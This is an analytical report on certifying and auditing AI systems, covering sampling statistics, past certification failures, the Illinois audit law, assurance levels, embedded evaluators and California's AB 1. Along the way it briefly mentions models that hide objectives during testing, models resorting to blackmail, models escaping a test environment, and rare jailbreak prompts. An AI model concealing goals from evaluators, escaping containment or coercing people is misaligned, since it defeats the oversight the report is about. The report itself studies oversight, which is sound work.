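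Such a test would also reject many good products. An assistant that fails once in 5,000 questions has one-fifth of the allowed failure rate, but would have a 45 percent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 questions. The certifier could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,740 questions for the same confidence. The certifier would also have to count every attempt, because a product exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time. A company that secretly took the test 14 times, with new questions each time, would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

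The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the certifier made its 3,000 questions by rewording the same 100, they might provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and a perfect score on 100 tests supports an upper limit of only about 3 percent on the error rate. If a new blood thinner comes on the market and customers ask about it, the old results provide little evidence of how the assistant will answer.

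Frequent changes to the product cause a bigger problem. Elm builds its assistant on another company's model, and when that company updates the model, the 3,000 correct answers come from an older version of the product. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after changes that the provider planned and documented in its original assessment. Elm could rerun the tests after each update, but it would need new questions each time because developers who have seen the old ones can train the model to answer them.

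The calculation fails when someone is trying to make the system misbehave. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to give instructions for a weapon. A certifier who tried 3,000 random prompts would have a 99.7 percent chance of missing it. An attacker would search for that prompt, then reuse it and perhaps post it online. To assess the risk of misuse, a certifier needs to know how much skill and time an attacker would need to find such a prompt, which random sampling cannot measure.

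It would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, to show that a flight-control system fails less than once in a billion hours. Aviation engineers therefore also follow a standard called DO-178, which requires them to trace each part of the software to a stated requirement. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way.

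The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. Still, aviation shows that certifying a process can produce very reliable software when engineers can connect the process to what the code does. Nobody can yet trace a language model's answers to its billions of learned numbers in the same way, so a good process is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

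### The PIP breast implants

In March 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The implants had the CE mark because TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved their design documents and PIP's quality system.

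TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and falsified records before the inspectors arrived. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud from PIP's invoices and delivery notes, which would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone.

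The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not given notified bodies a general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take such steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Whether TÜV Rheinland did enough is still disputed. An appeals court in Paris found it negligent in 2021, while the company maintained that PIP had deceived it. But under the 2017 ruling, a certifier could have met its general duties and still missed a fraud that went on for years.

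The EU then changed its rules with a 2017 regulation on medical devices, which required notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit to each manufacturer every five years and to test samples of its products. It also required teams of national and Commission experts to assess the notified bodies. These rules made certificates more trustworthy but harder to get. Too few notified bodies qualified in time, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to switch to the new rules.

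AI developers could commit a similar fraud more easily than PIP did. A company could submit a large, carefully tested model for assessment and then serve its customers a cheaper one, with no physical materials to hide. A certifier could guard against this by opening a customer account under another name and comparing the answers it gets with those of the certified model. Medical AI will be subject to the surprise visits in device law. The AI Act's own procedure for biometric systems requires periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit closely resembles the inspections that PIP passed, since it examines a company's management system at a time agreed in advance.

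### The case for independent certification and its critics

Supporters of certification want it to give careful companies a commercial advantage. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to the used-car market in economist George Akerlof's theory of "lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer one. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 percent thought companies with better AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

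Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that disclosure alone does not solve this, because a company that honestly documents its product's weaknesses gives competitors and people who want to sue it material to use against it. A rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. A trusted certifier could examine the weaknesses privately and publish only whether the product passed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to judge how a product affects people once it is in use, because tests before release cover only one moment. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, is promoting this kind of certification, but the argument about buyers is still sound.

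Critics can point to certificates that made matters worse. In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an American company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. Websites paid TRUSTe for their seals, as AI companies usually pay their certifiers.

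A certificate based on process can still do some good. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international workplace safety standard. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but that certification itself also reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard prescribed a management process, and it set no limit on accidents. But managers usually know when a worker has been hurt and can change the process that led to the injury. Fir may never find out that its software rejected a good applicant, so its process could run smoothly for years without correcting the error.

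This is a good reason to certify results where someone can measure them. A certifier could give Fir's software several thousand applications that experienced recruiters had already judged, repeat the test after major updates, and publish the error rate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would go further and ask for evidence that an AI system in a high-stakes setting does enough good to justify its risks. That would be far harder to certify, because two competent certifiers would probably agree on how many applications Fir's software misread but could easily disagree about whether it had improved hiring.

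## Independent audits: who checks, what they see and who acts on the result

An audit examines a company's conduct and records against stated criteria and ends in a report. An auditor who can read a developer's internal records can find out whether it ran the tests it promised, which nobody can learn from its website. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Illinois has already passed a law requiring such audits.

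### The Illinois audit rule

The Illinois General Assembly's act requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year from January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10, which covers safety frameworks, risk summaries and misleading statements.

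Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

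Suppose Alder, the American laboratory in the earlier examples, states in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons. It releases four models in a year and skips the test for one. In California, the attorney general would probably hear about this only from an employee. In Illinois, the auditor could compare the release dates with the test records and report a "material deviation", along with advice on how to prevent another and Alder's explanation. Alder would then have 30 days to publish the report and a summary, and to send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

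The attorney general could sue Alder for breaking its framework. A developer that has no audit faces the same penalties, at most $1 million for a first violation. It would very likely face a penalty, because a missing report is easy to notice, but the penalty may be smaller than the cost of the audit. For example, ten specialists who each earn $300,000 a year would cost $1.5 million for six months' work. Most developers would probably still pay for the audit to avoid bad publicity.

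The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, S. 8828, does not require an audit, though some accounts say it does. Law firms that compared the states' laws agree that it does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit among the features that Illinois added, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog in California or New York law".

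### What the Illinois rule leaves out

The state may never see the full report. A developer can redact it, as it can its other published documents, and officials receive the same redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general that right, according to the California Legislature's summary.

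Alder could therefore black out the paragraph about the skipped test and explain that it describes a security weakness. If that explanation were false, the redaction would break the law, but only Alder and its auditor would know. The act does not require the auditor to tell anyone else, and Alder can bind the auditor to confidentiality. The act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees, not the auditor's. By contrast, if a financial auditor finds a serious illegal act at a listed American company and management does not deal with it, the board must inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the auditor must do so if the board does not.

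The attorney general could probably get the full report during a lawsuit. Alder has to keep the report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward. The act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. But the attorney general would need a reason to sue, and Alder may have removed the paragraph that contains it.

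The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against, because Illinois, like California, leaves the content of the framework to the company. The auditor can recommend better procedures for complying with the framework, but the act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether Alder's capability thresholds are too high. A company with a weak framework can therefore get a clean report, and a customer who sees only the word "compliant" could easily take it to mean "safe".

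The audit also omits incident reports, because it covers only Section 10 and the duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15. An auditor would check whether Alder followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, but would not have to check whether Alder reported them to the state. This gap is significant after the summer of 2026, when most of what the public learned came from companies' voluntary disclosures.

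The rules on independence are also incomplete. The act does not clearly forbid an auditor from selling other services to the developer, and it lets the developer choose a new auditor each year. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have not yet agreed on standards for frontier AI, and no one licenses them.

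### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. One auditor may have watched a developer's staff run a test, while another read a memo about it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the first level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An auditor might test Alder's latest model and accept Alder's account of the training. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

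At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The auditor also examines the whole company, including models that only its staff use. At Alder, the auditor might interview engineers, read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and compare the company's account of how it trained its models with its records of computer use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

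The auditor has to take less on trust at AAL-3, and less still at AAL-4. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, such as a hidden training run or a doctored version of a model. No one can yet provide either level of audit, which would require independently verifying what ran on the company's hardware. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make that possible.

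Giving auditors access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on the company's premises, or using AI to summarize documents that auditors cannot see directly. Such summaries are less reassuring if the company supplies the AI that writes them.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days, for example if the developer updates the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They propose periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as management, new reviews triggered by a major release or serious incident, and continuous monitoring by software for the rest. An annual audit like the one Illinois requires is best suited to the slow-moving matters.

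The Illinois act does not specify an assurance level. The access it grants to "all materials reasonably necessary" could support something close to AAL-2, but an auditor who wanted to be rehired could interpret "necessary" narrowly. Requiring audit reports to state the assurance level on the front page would at least show readers which kind of audit was done.

Many of the paper's contributors would gain from more demand for audits because they work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that evaluate AI companies. The levels are still useful to a skeptic because they make it harder to present a superficial review as a thorough one.

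### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers gave outside evaluators access before any law required it. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

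OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can be reasonable when a report describes a flaw the company has not yet fixed, but it can also keep unfavorable findings from the public until after a product launch.

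These arrangements probably reveal more than the first Illinois audits will. Someone who works in the building for months can notice a problem that no checklist covers, and METR can compare practices at two rival companies. Anthropic's arrangement seems stronger on paper, because Anthropic has only a narrow power to redact and no veto. OpenAI's brings in more organizations with different skills, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem.

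Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for the government, which can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can only publish what it finds, so the only consequence of a bad report is publicity. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to continue its arrangement, and an evaluator who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to publish something that could end it. In the terms used earlier, embedded evaluation provides a serious independent check but creates no duty.

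### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides unusually good evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

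The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on hiring and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then returned to the plants and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate also earned more.

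Under the old system, plants chose their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants' emissions also fell, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator could close a plant by having its water and electricity cut off, so managers had good reason to fear an honest report.

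The re-checks worked even though engineers repeated only a fifth of the measurements. An auditor who invented ten readings would have had about an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them re-checked:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each of them contributed.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its law, and it could collect the auditors' fees the same way. Random assignment would be harder, because there may be only a dozen or so developers to audit and few organizations qualified to do it. A randomly chosen auditor might consult for a rival or lack the right skills. A state official could still choose from a short list of suitable auditors, which would remove most of the developer's influence.

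In Gujarat, an engineer could re-check a pollution reading by putting another probe in the same chimney. A second auditor could also re-check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether a test took place, who had access to the weights, or whether a published summary matched the internal report. A judgment that a model is too weak to help a terrorist would be much harder to re-check, because two honest evaluators who wrote different prompts could get different results.

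Gujarat's plants also had to meet a legal emissions limit that they had not written themselves. Reforms like Gujarat's could help the public learn whether Alder had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. The experiment gives no reason to expect truthful reports to change Alder's behavior if the state could do little in response.

### What behavioral tests can establish

Evaluators mostly learn about a model by giving it tasks, trying to provoke it into misbehaving, and recording what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this method cannot support some of the most important claims, such as that a model has no hidden objective. A model that concealed such an objective during testing would leave the same record as a model that never had one.

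Suppose an auditor starts out believing that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes a test. If a model with a hidden objective would always pass, the result is worthless and the probability remains 10 percent. If the test would catch such a model half the time, and never accuses an innocent one, the probability falls by about half:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

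Five independent tests of the same quality would reduce it to about 0.3 percent. The most obvious reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that tests can provide useful evidence without proof, as long as models sometimes fail to hide their objectives. But the tests are unlikely to be independent. A model that can tell that one test is a test can probably tell with the others too, and then the fifth pass adds almost nothing to the first. Nobody knows how often a capable model with a hidden objective would give itself away, so the auditor has to guess that rate, which is the most important number in the calculation.

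The argument also applies only to claims that something is absent. If a model gives working instructions for a cyberattack during a test, that is enough to show it can, without examining its internals. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for measuring bias, robustness and narrow capabilities.

A second reply to Seth and Sankarapu's paper is that the laws require less than its title suggests. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and concluded that California's SB 53 presumes evidence that independent verifiers cannot currently get. But SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they manage the risk that a model will evade control, not to prove that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law on paper even when outsiders can't check the underlying safety claim, and that narrower point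 seems right. Readers may then mistake a passed test for proof of something it could not have shown.

Others think auditors should focus on a developer's controls. If Alder assumes that its model may be untrustworthy, it can restrict what the model can reach, monitor its actions and require human approval for dangerous ones. An auditor can test these controls by attacking them. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such controls greatly reduced how often models resorted to blackmail, but object that the underlying tendency remained. That matters less if the controls are reliable. OpenAI's controls failed in July 2026, when its models escaped from a test environment, although an auditor who had attacked that environment first might have found the way out.

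Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine models' internal workings as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognize patterns in the numbers a model computes as it answers. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

When deception is rare, even that error rate can make most of the probe's alarms false. If 1,000 of a model's million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 950 of them but also flag about 9,990 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct. An auditor could still use it to choose which answers to investigate. Seth and Sankarapu agree that methods for reading a model's internals are not mature enough to settle the question by themselves. They propose adding probes and similar evidence to voluntary testing agreements before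 any law requires them.

The other obstacle is that a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which outside evaluators rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu based their assessment on the access evaluators had under agreements from 2024 and 2025, and the arrangements of autumn 2026 may have improved it. One of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, specializes in interpreting the internals of AI models.

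### Proposals for licensed verifiers and liability shields

Several legislators want governments to decide who is qualified to audit AI. According to DLA Piper, the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee the "independent verification organizations" that large frontier developers would hire as auditors. Licensing would fill one gap in the Illinois rule, because a verifier that approved everything could lose its license.

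The main objection is that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would then compete for customers who want good results, which can bias their findings, as the Gujarat experiment shows. The government could counter this by repeating some of the verifiers' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that Congress created after Enron, and standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping for the most lenient auditor. They also suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

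For three years after enactment, the draft would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). That could block the Illinois audit before federal verifiers had proved they could replace it. As of early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft.

Virginia has been more cautious. Its SB 384, already law, only directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would be feasible and what effects it would have. This does not check any company, and frontier models will have changed a great deal by the time legislators can act on the results. But the study could keep Virginia from requiring audits that too few people are qualified to perform, a problem that helped stall the Pentagon's cybersecurity program.

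Other proposals would protect companies from lawsuits if they pass an audit. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defense against injury lawsuits. By July 2026, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered the bill, it instead concerned a state commission on AI safety standards.

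Supporters of such a trade expect companies to volunteer for audits, and to open their records more willingly, in return for legal certainty. The objection is that a liability shield makes a lenient auditor more valuable. For the developer in the earlier safe harbor example, a passing grade could be worth up to $10 million a year, many times what an audit might cost. A shield would be easier to defend if the developer could not choose the auditor, or if injured people could sue a careless auditor.

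Brundage and colleagues propose a more limited protection for good-faith safety researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. Developers would remain liable for the harm their products cause. The protection would help an evaluator who fears a lawsuit for probing a model without permission.

### California's AB 1

California's Assembly Bill 1, introduced on December 7, 2026, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Alder could no longer pick the evaluator most likely to approve of it, which makes the proposal closer to the Gujarat reforms than the Illinois rule is.

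The bill would also change which companies face the strictest rules. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the text (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at the lower level.

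The bill would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could shut down a model's training, use or release in an emergency. An evaluator who discovered an escape like the one in July could therefore report it to an office with the power to act that day.

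A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, safety and serving customers. Independent verifiers would check the figures. The state could then limit the share that goes to frontier research, which makes SB 27 a much more aggressive proposal than AB 1.

Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AB 1, expects critics to call it regulatory capture, meaning that it would serve the large companies it supposedly regulates. He replies that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, which would put them at a disadvantage. This is a good answer to the charge that the bill is designed to keep small competitors out, but a weaker one to the concern that evaluators who spend years inside one company may gradually adopt its view of what is normal, which is another kind of capture. The state could rotate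 evaluators, but this would replace people who had learned how the company works.

The more serious objection is that California may lack the people to make the bill work. The state would have to compete for evaluators who understand frontier models with the companies they would evaluate. The Office of Emergency Services would also need experts to judge whether a warning justified stopping a product that millions of people use. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. They can begin work on the bill in January 2027, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

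Bank supervision suggests that good access and strong powers do not guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they had found. An evaluator inside Alder could likewise correctly judge a model dangerous and still fail to persuade an emergency agency to shut it down before anyone was hurt.
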